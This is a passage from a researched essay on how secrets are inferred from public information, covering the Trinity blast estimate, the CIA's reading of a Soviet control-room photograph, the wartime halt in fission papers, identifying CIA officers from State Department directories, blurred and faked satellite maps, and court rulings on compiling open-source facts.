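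But the rough size of the explosion was no secret. On August 6, 1945, President Truman had announced that the Hiroshima bomb was more powerful than 20,000 tons of TNT. The Trinity test used the other type of bomb, the one dropped on Nagasaki, but a reader could guess that its explosion was of similar size.

Taylor was also an insider. Brown's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* describes how he estimated the power of a uranium bomb for British officials in May 1941, and how the head of the American project later wanted him at Los Alamos so badly that a British colleague thought "anything short of kidnapping would be justified." According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Geoffrey Taylor*, he first arrived at Los Alamos in May 1944 and watched the Trinity test in person.

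Taylor's calculation did not use anything he had learned there. Still, knowing the approximate answer would have made it easier to choose between values of γ that gave yields from 9.5 to 34 kilotons. Taylor gave physical reasons for his choice, and there is no evidence that he worked backwards. An outsider could also have used Truman's figure of 20,000 tons as a guide, though the calculation would then have revealed less.

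The Soviet Union had little to gain from Taylor's paper. The Soviet physicist Leonid Sedov had published a solution to the blast problem in 1946, so Soviet scientists could have analyzed Mack's pictures themselves. They also had the data Klaus Fuchs had passed on, and they had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, before Taylor submitted his measurements.

### The control room in Sverdlovsk

The CIA's calculation was more useful in practice. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked in the agency's Nuclear Energy Division, described it in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), written for the CIA's classified journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. The division wanted to know how much plutonium and enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making. Lowenhaupt explains that a plant's output is proportional to the electricity it uses, so an estimate of the power supply would help the division estimate production.

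Three sites in the Urals mattered most: Kyshtym, which made plutonium; Verkh Neyvinsk, which enriched uranium; and a complex near Nizhnyaya Tura, whose purpose nobody at the CIA knew. The Soviet authorities built such places deep in forests and left them off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article on nuclear intelligence. They also classified information about electricity in the Urals and censored articles on the subject. The CIA had only two serious studies of the whole power network, both German intelligence reports from 1944.

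Aerial reconnaissance of the Urals was difficult. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls proposing to fly a bomber from Iran over the Urals and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. The secretary of state refused permission in December 1949.

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, showed Lowenhaupt a photograph in the July issue of *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine. The photograph was of the dispatching office in Sverdlovsk that ran the Urals power system. A wall-sized diagram behind the operators showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. The censor had taped over the names and meters, and somebody had cropped the picture. Reeves had never seen a Soviet control room and did not know what the symbols meant.

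### How Reeves rebuilt the grid

Reeves first recognized the Kama hydroelectric station, which had 24 small generators. The tape hid its name, but the lines connected to a long panel in the lower left of the picture formed the same pattern as in a Soviet trade journal's diagram of the station.

Soviet publications had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met another line from the east. Reeves traced these lines on the board and identified the panels at their ends. A British delegation had visited two power plants in the region in 1957 and counted five generators at one and eight at the other. The panels Reeves had matched to those plants had five and eight dots. He concluded that the dots stood for generators and that north was roughly to the left on the board and east toward the top.

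It was harder to tell where two lines from Nizhnyaya Tura went. The technical press had reported that both ran to Sverdlovsk, but the picture showed only one line arriving there from the north. A book published in late 1958 for the 40th anniversary of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. He worked out that both lines ran there and only one continued to Sverdlovsk. Photographs from a reconnaissance balloon later showed that the route bypassed the nearest large industrial city, so the whole power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed to supply the two secret sites.

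Reeves took about three months to understand the picture and another two to work out what it implied. He recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, four reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returning prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He also found a second copy of the *Ogonëk* picture that showed slightly more at the top, including a substation at Verkh Neyvinsk that was cut off in the first copy.

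Most of this work consisted of linking the photograph to other data, rather than reading a secret directly from it. Much of that data was not public, and ordinary readers of *Ogonëk* had no access to reconnaissance balloons or interviews with former prisoners. The photograph gave analysts a framework into which they could fit journal references to particular power lines and generators.

### How well the estimate held up

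In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%. This was about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge used. He put Kyshtym at 150 megawatts, give or take 30%, and the unknown site at up to 100 megawatts.

That July a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites, but clouds covered the third, Kyshtym. The pictures showed that the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura made and stored nuclear weapons, and that Reeves had been right about its substations. His estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk was about 10% too high, within his stated margin.

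This is good evidence, though a Soviet record of the plant's electricity use would be stronger. The CIA's analysts also inferred the power supply from the U-2 pictures, so the comparison checked one estimate against another, and it covered only one of the two main figures. Lowenhaupt also admired the colleague he was writing about, and the house journal is more likely to publish articles about successes than failures.

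The picture gave the CIA this information perhaps a few months before a U-2 flight would have. But Reeves could not have known in 1958 that the flight would happen, and he still had the only estimate for Kyshtym. Soviet officials probably did not know how useful the picture had been. Lowenhaupt's article was secret until the CIA approved its release in 1994.

### How errors carry through the calculation

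An observer can calculate a secret from a known law only if they can estimate every other quantity in it. Taylor could look up the density of air and calculate *K*. The CIA could compare Verkh Neyvinsk with Oak Ridge because the United States knew how much enriched uranium its own plant produced per megawatt.

The precision of the estimate depends on the form of the law. In Taylor's formula, the energy varies with the fifth power of the radius, so a radius that is 10% too large makes the estimate about 60% too high (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), and one that is 10% too small makes it about 40% too low (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). For small errors, the percentage error in the energy is roughly five times the error in the radius, minus twice the error in the time, plus the errors in the density and *K*.

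Blurry photographs make the radius hard to measure, and a small error in the radius causes a large error in the calculated energy. *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test* (2024) includes new measurements of the same pictures. In one frame, the new radius differs from Taylor's by 2.3 meters, which changes the energy by about 3,000 tons of TNT. The textbook's 140 meters is 5% more than the 133 meters from Taylor's line, but it raises the energy by nearly 30%.

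Estimates of enriched uranium from electricity use are much less sensitive to error, because a 10% error in the power changes the estimated output by 10%. The main uncertainty is the plant's efficiency. If Verkh Neyvinsk used half as much power as Oak Ridge, it made half as much enriched uranium at equal efficiency, but only 40% as much if it needed 25% more power for each kilogram. Estimating a data center's computing from its electricity use would depend on the efficiency of the chips in the same way.

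Subtracting one estimate from another can also magnify errors. While Reeves traced power lines, the CIA's economists tried to estimate all the electricity generated in the area and subtract what ordinary industry and households used. A 1961 CIA report, based on satellite photographs, put the generating capacity of the Urals at about 6,500 megawatts. A 10% error in a total that size would be 650 megawatts, almost two-thirds of Reeves's figure for the enrichment plant.

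It also matters which quantity the government publishes. Taylor's original task in 1941 was to predict the blast from the energy. The radius varies with the fifth root of the energy, so a 10% error in the energy changes the predicted radius by only about 2%. Publishing only a rough figure for the energy would therefore do little to hide the radius.

Rounding the radius would have hidden the energy better. If Mack's report had given the radius at 25 milliseconds as 150 meters, rounded to the nearest 50, the true value could have been anywhere from 125 to 175 meters, and the largest possible energy would have been more than five times the smallest. But if the report had given 25 rounded radii at different times, an observer could have recovered much of the precision by ruling out every energy that did not fit all of them.

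## When an omission reveals the secret: missing papers, staff lists and blurred maps

The Soviet censor who prepared the Sverdlovsk photograph taped over the names across the whole board, so the tape did not reveal which power stations supplied secret plants. Censors are often more selective, and observers can then learn from what is missing. This happened with physics journals during the Second World War, with the US State Department's staff directories in the 1970s and with a Russian map service in 2018.

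### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

In December 1938 scientists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, there could be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to keep further results from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes the plan that he and several friends proposed in March 1939. Physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would send their papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them.

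Leading British physicists supported the plan, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris turned it down. One reason was an American news release that wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with the group's discovery and made it seem that the important facts were already getting out. Joliot's next paper, in April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and helped start government research in Britain and Germany.

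After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Most Americans carried on until June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley described making a new element from uranium, the first step toward plutonium. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a new subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors and proposed a voluntary system. Editors would send him any paper on fission, and the committee would pass it around by mail, then clear it or hold it back. A limited number of researchers could still read the sensitive papers. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so young physicists would not lose the credit. Physical Review, the main American journal, printed its withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

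The system was running within weeks, with no government involvement. A few physicists had held back results before it existed, including one that was very valuable. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Szilard wanted them not to publish the figure. Fermi thought this was absurd but kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University, asked him to. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of.

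But while the physicists could hide what their papers contained, they could not hide that the papers had stopped, and nobody tried very hard to. While Berkeley's giant new cyclotron was still half-built, Time magazine reported that American scientific journals had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that atom-smashing research at the university was now secret. It added that Physical Review had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

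The government later censored the press in a similar way. *Beyond “Deadline”* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017) recounts that in June 1943 the Office of Censorship sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station. The note asked editors not to mention atomic energy, atomic fission, heavy water or cyclotrons, which gave more than 13,000 newsrooms a list of subjects the government wanted to keep secret.

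### What Georgy Flyorov noticed

Georgy Flyorov was a young Soviet physicist who in 1940 had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. He searched some foreign journals for articles on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a fission bomb and that the Soviet Union needed its own program.

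This was a good inference because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, with about a hundred papers published in 1939. If a reader expects *m* papers in some period, and papers appear independently of each other, the chance of seeing none is e^−*m*. Suppose the war had reduced fission research by 90%, so that Flyorov could expect only ten papers a year. The chance of a year with none would be e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. For an obscure subject with one paper every two years, the chance would be e^−0.5, or about 61%, so a reader could infer little from a year without papers. An AI laboratory that stopped publishing on a technique would likewise reveal more if it had been publishing on it every month.

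The calculation rules out luck, but not innocent explanations such as physicists all moving to radar. The silence was also better evidence of secrecy than of progress. When Breit's committee began work, the US government's uranium committee was almost inactive, so anyone who dated the American bomb program from the last published papers would have put it too early. German physicists had also gone quiet, and Germany never came close to building a bomb.

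### How much the letter mattered beside espionage

Flyorov's letter probably played a smaller part in starting the Soviet bomb program than popular accounts sometimes suggest. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these secret reports led the Kremlin to take more interest in its nuclear scientists. Flyorov wrote his letter months later. Spies could also describe the work, whereas Flyorov could only infer from the journals that it existed.

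Flyorov was not the first Soviet scientist to ask for a military program either. Maslov (1941) had argued for one that February in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, citing research papers, most of them from abroad. Foreign physicists' papers suggested to Maslov that a bomb might be possible, and the later absence of such papers suggested to Flyorov that somebody was building one.

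The letter may still have helped. Spies can be deceived or pass on planted documents, but Soviet officials could check the journals themselves, and the missing papers supported the spies' reports. In September 1942, about five months after the letter, the Soviet government ordered work on uranium to resume. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, as intelligence confirmed that the Western project existed.

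Withholding the papers therefore still looks like the right decision. Publishing the carbon measurement could have given Germany a much easier route to a reactor, while Moscow learned little from the papers' absence that its spies were not already reporting.

### John Marks and the State Department directories

CIA officers abroad mostly worked out of American embassies and posed as diplomats. John Marks (1974), who had worked for the State Department, explained in the Washington Monthly article *How to Spot a Spook* that the department gave them diplomatic immunity and the same titles and calling cards as real diplomats. He showed how to tell the two groups apart using the department's own directories. The magazine's editors wrote that they wanted to hasten the day when intelligence agencies gave up covert operations and focused on collecting and analyzing open-source information.

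These public directories listed people's postings and summarized their careers. The entries for CIA officers tended to look different from those for diplomats, although none identified anyone as a CIA officer. The department mostly reserved its main career category for its own diplomats and put CIA officers in another, which it also used for genuine specialists. A diplomat's entry usually listed a series of specific jobs, while a CIA officer's might have a gap or a vague earlier post at a military department.

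Neither clue was reliable alone. Suppose a directory lists 1,000 people, of whom 100 work for the CIA (all numbers here are invented). If 90% of the CIA officers and 20% of the others are in the unusual job category, the category contains 90 CIA officers and 180 other people, so a guess based on it is wrong two times out of three. Now suppose 80% of the CIA officers and 5% of the others have a vague early career, whatever their category. Then 72 CIA officers and nine other people fit both clues, so a guess based on both is right 89% of the time.

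It is also wrong nine times in every 81, and each mistake puts a genuine diplomat under a suspicion that is very hard to disprove. Mistakes will be more common if the clues tend to occur together among genuine specialists.

The State Department responded by closing the directories to the public over the next few years. Old copies remained in libraries and stayed useful because an intelligence career lasts decades. *Dirty Work* (Agee and Wolf, 1978), a book about the CIA in Western Europe, reprinted Marks's article. Its front matter includes a letter from the CIA's general counsel asking for a prompt meeting with one of the agency's lawyers.

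The argument over harm centered on Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, whom gunmen killed outside his home in December 1975. CounterSpy, a magazine hostile to the agency, had published his name, and an Athens newspaper had printed it a month before the murder. The CIA and its supporters blamed the exposure, and Congress later passed a law against revealing the identities of covert agents. Critics replied that an East German book had named Welch in 1968 and that his house was well known as the station chief's residence. Even if someone first identified Welch from the directories, the killers had easier ways to find him, so the murder is weak evidence that the directories were dangerous.

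Evidence could not have settled part of the disagreement. The CIA counted an officer's loss of cover as harm even if nobody attacked the officer, because it could end a career and endanger informants. Marks's editors published the article in order to expose officers.

The Soviet Union probably learned less from the directories than journalists and militants did. Embassies have to tell host governments who their diplomats are, and a large intelligence service could keep its own files on the diplomats' careers.

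### The blurred sites on Yandex Maps

Yandex is a Russian technology company whose map service includes satellite images. In 2018 Matt Korda, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, noticed that Yandex had blurred particular places in Israel and Turkey beyond recognition. He listed more than 300 of them, including airfields, ports, bunkers, nuclear facilities and ordinary-looking buildings on city streets. He reported the find in the federation's *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities*.

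The method needed more patience than skill. Korda searched the whole map for blurry patches, then looked up the same places on Google Earth, where they were visible. Analysts call this "tipping and cueing", which means using one data set to decide where to look in another. The blur showed a site's position and exact outline, and the clear image showed what was inside, such as runways or storage bunkers. The images of Israel were less detailed because a 1997 US law limited what American companies could publish, but an airfield is easy to recognize even in a coarse picture.

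The blurs greatly reduced the area an analyst would have to search. Israel and Turkey together cover about 800,000 square kilometers. Even if the blurred sites averaged a full square kilometer, which is a high estimate for a building on a city street, they would cover only about 300 square kilometers, or less than one part in 2,500 of the two countries.

In earlier work, Korda had found four likely Patriot air-defense missile sites in Israel from the interference their radars caused in satellite images. Yandex had blurred all four, which he took as confirmation that they were military. He thought the company had almost certainly acted at the request of the two governments, so the blurring was close to an official confirmation.

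Many of the 300 places were not secret. For example, specialists have written for decades about Incirlik, a Turkish air base that hosts American nuclear bombs. Korda's list probably added the most new information about the ordinary-looking buildings, which nobody would have picked out on Google Earth without a reason to look. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the list.

Yandex replied that it was following local rules and that its map of Israel matched the government's own public map. Korda's follow-up for the Federation of American Scientists, *Israel’s Official Map Replaces Military Bases with Fake Farms and Deserts*, found that the government had painted over its bases rather than just blurring them. Identical patches of farmland covered an air base and a suspected missile store nearby. At another air base, someone had pasted in a distinctively colored piece of desert from five kilometers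 away.

Malaysia asked Google Earth not to blur any of its sensitive sites, because blurring would reveal them, according to Trajectory Magazine's *When Selective Blurring Backfires*.

### Russia blurs its own bases

As of 2018, Yandex had not blurred anything inside Russia. It began blurring sites there after Ukrainian drones started to strike deep in the country. In December 2024 a Moscow court ordered the company to hide an oil refinery at Ryazan that Ukraine had hit several times, and by June 2026 Nordic and Baltic journalists had counted 119 blurred sites near Russia's western border. Their count includes 31 sites connected with the arms industry, 29 air bases and four nuclear weapons sites, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian maps blurred 119 of Russia’s own military sites*.

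Blurring may be worthwhile even if it shows where a site is. Johan Huovinen, a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Swedish Defence University, pointed out that people choosing targets study the types of buildings, the antennas and other equipment. InternetUA's *Yandex почав приховувати військові об’єкти в Росії* (2026) reports his view that Russia probably wanted to hide those details from the public. This makes sense for a well-known air base, where the blur gives away almost nothing, but less so when another company's images show the same antennas. Korda told the journalists that the censorship was not worth the effort for this reason.

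Russia's blurs are also a less reliable guide to military sites than the Israeli and Turkish ones. The journalists found a lingerie shop among the blurred places. The Barents Observer, a Norwegian news site, found that Yandex had blurred a cemetery in Severomorsk, apparently to hide military losses. It also found that Yandex had not blurred the top-secret base for special-purpose submarines in Olenya Bay.

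### Why a hidden item has to look ordinary

Flyorov learned from the missing papers that secret programs probably existed and roughly when the secrecy began, but not where they were or who ran them. The directories identified people, with some errors. The Yandex blurs gave locations to within a few meters.

In each case, observers could tell the hidden items from the ones left visible. An omission or blur is informative to the extent that secret items are more likely than ordinary ones to be omitted or blurred. Yandex blurred almost nothing in Israel and Turkey except sensitive sites, so a blur there was close to proof that a site was sensitive.

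A censor can make secret items stand out less by hiding ordinary ones too, or by publishing decoys that make the secret ones look ordinary. The table shows what this would involve in each case.

| Case | Hide more | Make the secret items look ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fission papers | Hold back papers in other branches of physics | Keep printing harmless papers on fission |
| Staff directories | Withdraw the whole directory | Give CIA officers the same job category and equally detailed careers |
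| Satellite maps | Reduce the detail for the whole country | Paint farmland or forest over the bases |

Hiding sensitive sites among ordinary ones takes a lot of extra blurring. If Yandex had blurred *n* ordinary places as well as the 300 sensitive ones, the chance that any given blur covered a sensitive site would have been 300 ÷ (300 + *n*). Reducing this to 10% would have required blurring 2,700 ordinary places, and reducing it to 1% would have required 29,700. The extra blurs would also need believable shapes and sizes, and analysts could still rule them out by checking Google Earth, so this kind of padding works only if nobody else publishes the missing data.

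Treating everything alike avoids having to choose believable dummies. The 1997 US law blurred images of all of Israel, so the blur did not single out any base, but town planners and farmers also got worse images. In spring 2026 the American satellite company Planet went further and withheld its images of the Middle East at the Trump administration's request, which also kept journalists and researchers from using them to check events in the war.

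### Decoys and the damage to trust

A decoy can make a map or directory look complete, but a bad one is easy to spot. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Yandex had covered a missile site near Kronstadt, outside St. Petersburg, with copied forest. The Insider's *Russian tech giant Yandex puts fake forest over satellite image* describes visible seams and repeated clumps of trees. Marko Eklund, a former Finnish military intelligence officer, had already identified launchers and radars there in a Google Earth image from 2022. According to Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026), he told Yle that the fake forest made no sense "from an operational standpoint" because Ukraine and Western militaries don't rely on Yandex for their information.

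AI could let governments hide sites in satellite images without leaving a visible blur. On July 30, 2026, Google Earth introduced a tool that let users generate realistic fake satellite images, then announced after a day of criticism that it was temporarily withdrawing it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Korda warned that a government could ask a map company under its influence to alter the image of a missile silo until it no longer looked suspicious. There would then be no blur to prompt anyone to look for a better picture. Korda did not expect this to fool another country's military intelligence, but thought it could fool the journalists and independent researchers who depend on public images.

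The main objection to decoys is that they deceive the public most reliably, because the strongest adversaries have their own satellites and spies. Once people know that some records are false, they also have a reason to doubt the true ones, and an official caught by a genuine photograph can call it a fake. Soviet citizens had to find their way with maps that put rivers and streets in the wrong places. In 1988 the country's chief mapmaker admitted that it had falsified almost all its public maps for 50 years on the orders of the secret police.

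False staff records would have had a similar drawback. Marks's method would have failed if the State Department had given CIA officers invented careers that nobody could tell from real ones. But foreigners would then have had more reason to suspect every American diplomat.

True material can also serve as a decoy. If enough accurate but harmless papers on fission had kept appearing, Flyorov would have had much less to notice. Breit's committee did clear some papers, but apparently too few to hide the gap. A publisher with no such harmless material can still avoid publishing anything false by openly withholding a whole category, as the State Department in effect did with its directories.

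## When compiling public facts is treated as a crime or a secret

A government that wants to punish someone for inferring a secret from public facts has to argue that putting the facts together was itself wrong. Courts have disagreed about this. In 1945 an American appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled public facts about the US aircraft industry and sent them to Nazi Germany. In 1982 Norway's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two peace researchers for a report on intelligence stations, which they said they had based on open sources.

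A government can also act earlier by withholding a fact that is harmless on its own, in case somebody combines it with others. US agencies have often won in court with this mosaic argument.

### Heine's reports on American aircraft

Heine was a German-born mechanic who became a US citizen in 1920 and ran Ford's business in Berlin. According to *United States v. Heine* (Hand, 1945), the German carmaker Volkswagenwerke had asked him to find out what he could about the American car and aviation industries. Within weeks of returning to the United States in May 1940, he was sending reports on aviation to addresses in New York and in Lima, Peru, for forwarding to Germany.

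Heine read magazines, newspapers and technical catalogues, wrote to manufacturers, talked to one or two factory employees and visited the exhibits at the New York World's Fair. He condensed this into reports on the types and numbers of planes that companies were making or planned to make, and on the factories' locations, capacity and number of employees. Anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have collected the same facts.

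Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to send a foreign country information "relating to the national defense", a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiring to act as a foreign agent without registering. A jury convicted him of both, but Judge Learned Hand's court reversed the espionage conviction.

The espionage law covered information that the sender meant to be used against the United States or "to the advantage of a foreign nation". Hand pointed out that this included friendly nations, so a rule that made Heine guilty would also make it a crime to send the same report to an ally in peacetime. Because a modern war draws on the whole economy, almost any fact could relate to national defense. Under such a rule, sending a railway map to someone in Britain could be a crime, and Hand did not believe Congress had meant that.

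Hand then considered a narrower reading, in which the law covered only things made or stockpiled for the armed forces, which would still have covered the military planes in Heine's reports. But people were free to pass on whatever the armed services had published, and he saw no difference between those facts and facts the services had never tried to withhold. No official had asked the manufacturers to keep quiet. He concluded that Americans could lawfully send abroad any information they could lawfully spread at home.

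The remaining issue was Heine's work in sorting and condensing the facts. Hand held that the law did not prohibit making public information "more readily available for use." In his view, saving a foreign government the trouble of arranging public facts was not the kind of advantage the law was about, though he did not claim that the reports were useless to Germany.

Hand's court upheld Heine's other conviction, for failing to register as a foreign agent, for which he had already served his sentence. Volkswagenwerke had never made airplanes, so the jury could reasonably conclude that the real customer was the German government. A registration law seems a sensible way to deal with someone like Heine, because it punishes secretly working for a foreign state without requiring anyone to decide whether a list of factories is a secret.

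### What Hand's ruling leaves open

Hand was interpreting a statute, not the Constitution, so Congress could change the result by passing a clearer law. The Supreme Court declined to review the case, so the ruling binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Despite the ruling, a judge blocked The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article in 1979 under the separate law on Restricted Data.

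More importantly, Hand treated the armed services' silence as consent. If the Army had asked aircraft companies to keep their production figures confidential, Heine might well have lost. Seven years later, in *United States v. Rosenberg*, Hand's court, the Second Circuit, summarized the rule as protecting the disclosure of information that the armed forces "had consented to have made public". Readers of that summary could easily miss that Hand counted silence as consent.

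When officials say nothing about a public fact, such as a factory's headcount, their silence is poor evidence that they judged it harmless, because they may never have thought about it. But it would be worse for everyone else if people couldn't rely on that silence, because they would have to guess which public facts officials would have withheld after considering them.

### The Norwegian phone books

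In Norway, an activist named Ivar Johansen worked out where several military intelligence stations were. Nils Petter Gleditsch recalls in an interview with Waage, in *A Social Democratic Peace*, that Johansen used the phone book and a civil servants' union journal, which printed the number of votes cast in some of the union's local sections. Prosecutors charged Johansen and several others with violating national security. Their lawyers asked Gleditsch, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), and Owen Wilkes, a New Zealander who had worked with him there, to testify for the defense.

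To show that such information was not secret, the two men decided to find it again, more systematically. The phone book generally listed the installations as "Defense stations". They worked backward year by year through the national phone company's collection of old directories until each entry disappeared, which told them roughly when the station had opened.

Next they traveled to the stations and, from places open to the public, photographed and sketched the antennas. They compared these with pictures in *Jane's Military Communications* and other handbooks, and used technical journals and US congressional hearings to help work out what the equipment was for. They found that a station at Karasjok, in the far north, recorded radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, and they suspected that another intercepted foreign embassies' radio traffic. Their method was mostly to link each station's location,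 which they got from the phone book, with the purpose its antennas suggested.

Their report, *Intelligence Installations in Norway*, came out in 1979, just before Gleditsch testified. According to Mosey's *New Zealander in a Norwegian spy trial*, it named 11 American electronic spy stations. Norwegians mostly operated the stations but the United States paid for them, which was awkward for a government that did not allow foreign bases in peacetime. The Christian Science Monitor's *Norway nets its own spies* reported that the Norwegian government had financed the research.

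### Why the Norwegian courts convicted

Prosecutors charged Gleditsch and Wilkes under the national security provisions of the penal code. Straffelovkommisjonen's *Rikets sikkerhet* (2003), a report by a government-appointed committee on criminal law, explains how Norwegian courts understood the main offense. The offense was revealing something that ought to stay secret for the sake of national security. A matter could be secret if few people knew about it and revealing it would harm national security. A compilation of facts from open sources could also be secret if it gave insight into a hidden matter.

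Norwegians called this the puzzle principle. In 1954 and 1968, courts had already used it to convict people of spying for the Soviet Union. Gleditsch and Wilkes, however, had published their findings under their own names. The committee recognized that free speech is a much harder issue when the defendants are critics of a government's security policy rather than spies, but Norway's Supreme Court had not treated the constitution's free speech clause as an obstacle to such convictions.

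The defendants' photographs and sketches broke a 1914 law on military secrets, which weakened their claim to have used only open sources. Signs at the stations warned that the law applied there. Gleditsch admitted to Waage that he had never bothered to read the law. He thought the breach would normally have led to a mild penalty, but that it strengthened the puzzle argument because one of the pieces was illegal. The case therefore doesn't quite show that Norway would have convicted someone for compiling purely public facts, although the committee's account of the law suggests that it could.

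In 1981 the Oslo City Court gave each man a suspended six-month prison sentence. It also fined each of them 10,000 kroner, about $2,200, and ordered them to pay a similar amount in court costs (The Press (1982), a New Zealand newspaper). According to davidrobie.nz's *Owen Wilkes*, the court held that a combination of open sources could damage national security. Both sides appealed, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1982. Two of its five judges wanted to send the men to prison.

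### Objections to the puzzle principle

Gleditsch considered the principle a threat to free speech and free research. Few people agreed with him in 1979, and most of PRIO's senior researchers publicly criticized the report. By the time of the trial, several newspapers and politicians had come to share his view, including Reiulf Steen, who had just stepped down as leader of the governing Labor Party. Gleditsch also complained that Norway routinely classified military information that anyone could find in American publications.

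The main practical objection is that the Soviet Union could read the same phone books. It shared a border with Norway and had far more reason than two peace researchers to find out which stations were listening to it. The report may have saved Soviet analysts some work, but the authorities would have protected the stations better by keeping them out of the directory. They do not seem to have learned this, since in 2010 journalists from the broadcaster NRK found sensitive defense information in phone directories and other registers, as they describe in SKUP's *Sikkerhetstabbene i det hemmelige Norge* (2010).

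Prosecuting the researchers also had the same drawback as suing The Progressive, because it helped confirm the information. The committee notes that the Norwegian offense has an unwritten condition that the information must be correct. A guilty verdict therefore confirmed that at least part of the report was right, though not which part. Without the trial, a foreign reader might have doubted that two left-wing academics could tell different antennas apart.

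Gleditsch told Waage that if he had shown the report to his colleagues first, they might have advised him to cut some of the detail, and that this might have been good advice. He could probably have made his political point, that the United States was paying for secret stations on Norwegian soil, without describing each station. Official opinion of the work later improved. In 2009 the Research Council of Norway gave him its prize for outstanding research, and the citation mentioned his work on the intelligence services (Gleditsch 2015, *Surveillance Under Control?*).

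### Two ways to judge a compilation

Hand asked whether the government had tried to protect the individual facts, while the Norwegian courts asked what a reader could learn from all of them together. Under Hand's approach, the phone book entries would have been safe to use because the state's own phone company had printed them, but the antennas behind the warning signs might not have been. Heine would probably have done badly in Norway, where the 1914 law even made it a crime to collect non-secret information likely to help a wartime enemy, unless the circumstances suggested a legitimate purpose.

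The Norwegian approach matches the danger more closely, since a foreign government cares about the whole picture, not how anyone obtained it. But it makes a bad criminal law, because researchers who don't know a secret can't tell in advance whether their finished picture will match it. The more accurate the research, the more likely it is to be a crime. Hand's rule leaves some dangerous compilations unpunished, but people can at least know when they are breaking it, and it encourages the government to protect the facts it cares about.

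### The US rule on compilations

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's 2009 order applies to the government's own files. It lets officials classify a compilation if the combination reveals an association or relationship that the individual items do not, and if that association or relationship meets the order's normal standards for classification.

Those standards are demanding as written. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must concern one of eight listed subjects, such as military plans or intelligence activities. An authorized official must expect its disclosure to cause damage that the official can describe. Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether to classify it, and they may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

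The rule covers only information that the government owns or controls, so it would not cover a private person's notes from magazines or phone books. The definition of Restricted Data has no such limit. Officials can also classify a file after somebody has asked for it, provided that a senior official takes part and they consider each document separately. An agency might not notice that its unclassified records add up to a secret until a journalist requests all of them, and it could still classify them then.

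The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' undated guide *Exemption 1* describes the 2009 executive order on classification as the current one. A president can replace it without asking Congress. Presidents have set classification rules by executive order since Truman did so in 1951, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition*.

The compilation rule is narrower than the mosaic argument. It lets an agency withhold a collection while the separate items stay unclassified, so a requester could in theory ask for them one at a time. To refuse those requests, the agency needs the mosaic argument, which applies to single items.

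### How the mosaic argument won over the courts

People can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses. Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold records that are "in fact properly classified". Congress added those words in 1974 to let judges check whether a classification was justified, which the Supreme Court had ruled they could not do. In practice, judges have seldom questioned the agencies' decisions.

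*Halkin v. Helms*, a 1978 appeals court decision, popularized the comparison of modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of small pieces. The case concerned whether the National Security Agency had intercepted antiwar activists' messages, and the court let the government refuse even to confirm whose messages it had intercepted.

The Supreme Court endorsed similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* in 1985. The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions involved in MKULTRA, the CIA's program of experiments on controlling human behavior. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources, and the institutions' names because an observer might use them to identify the researchers. The Court thought the director of central intelligence's decisions deserved great deference because he knew the whole picture and judges did not.

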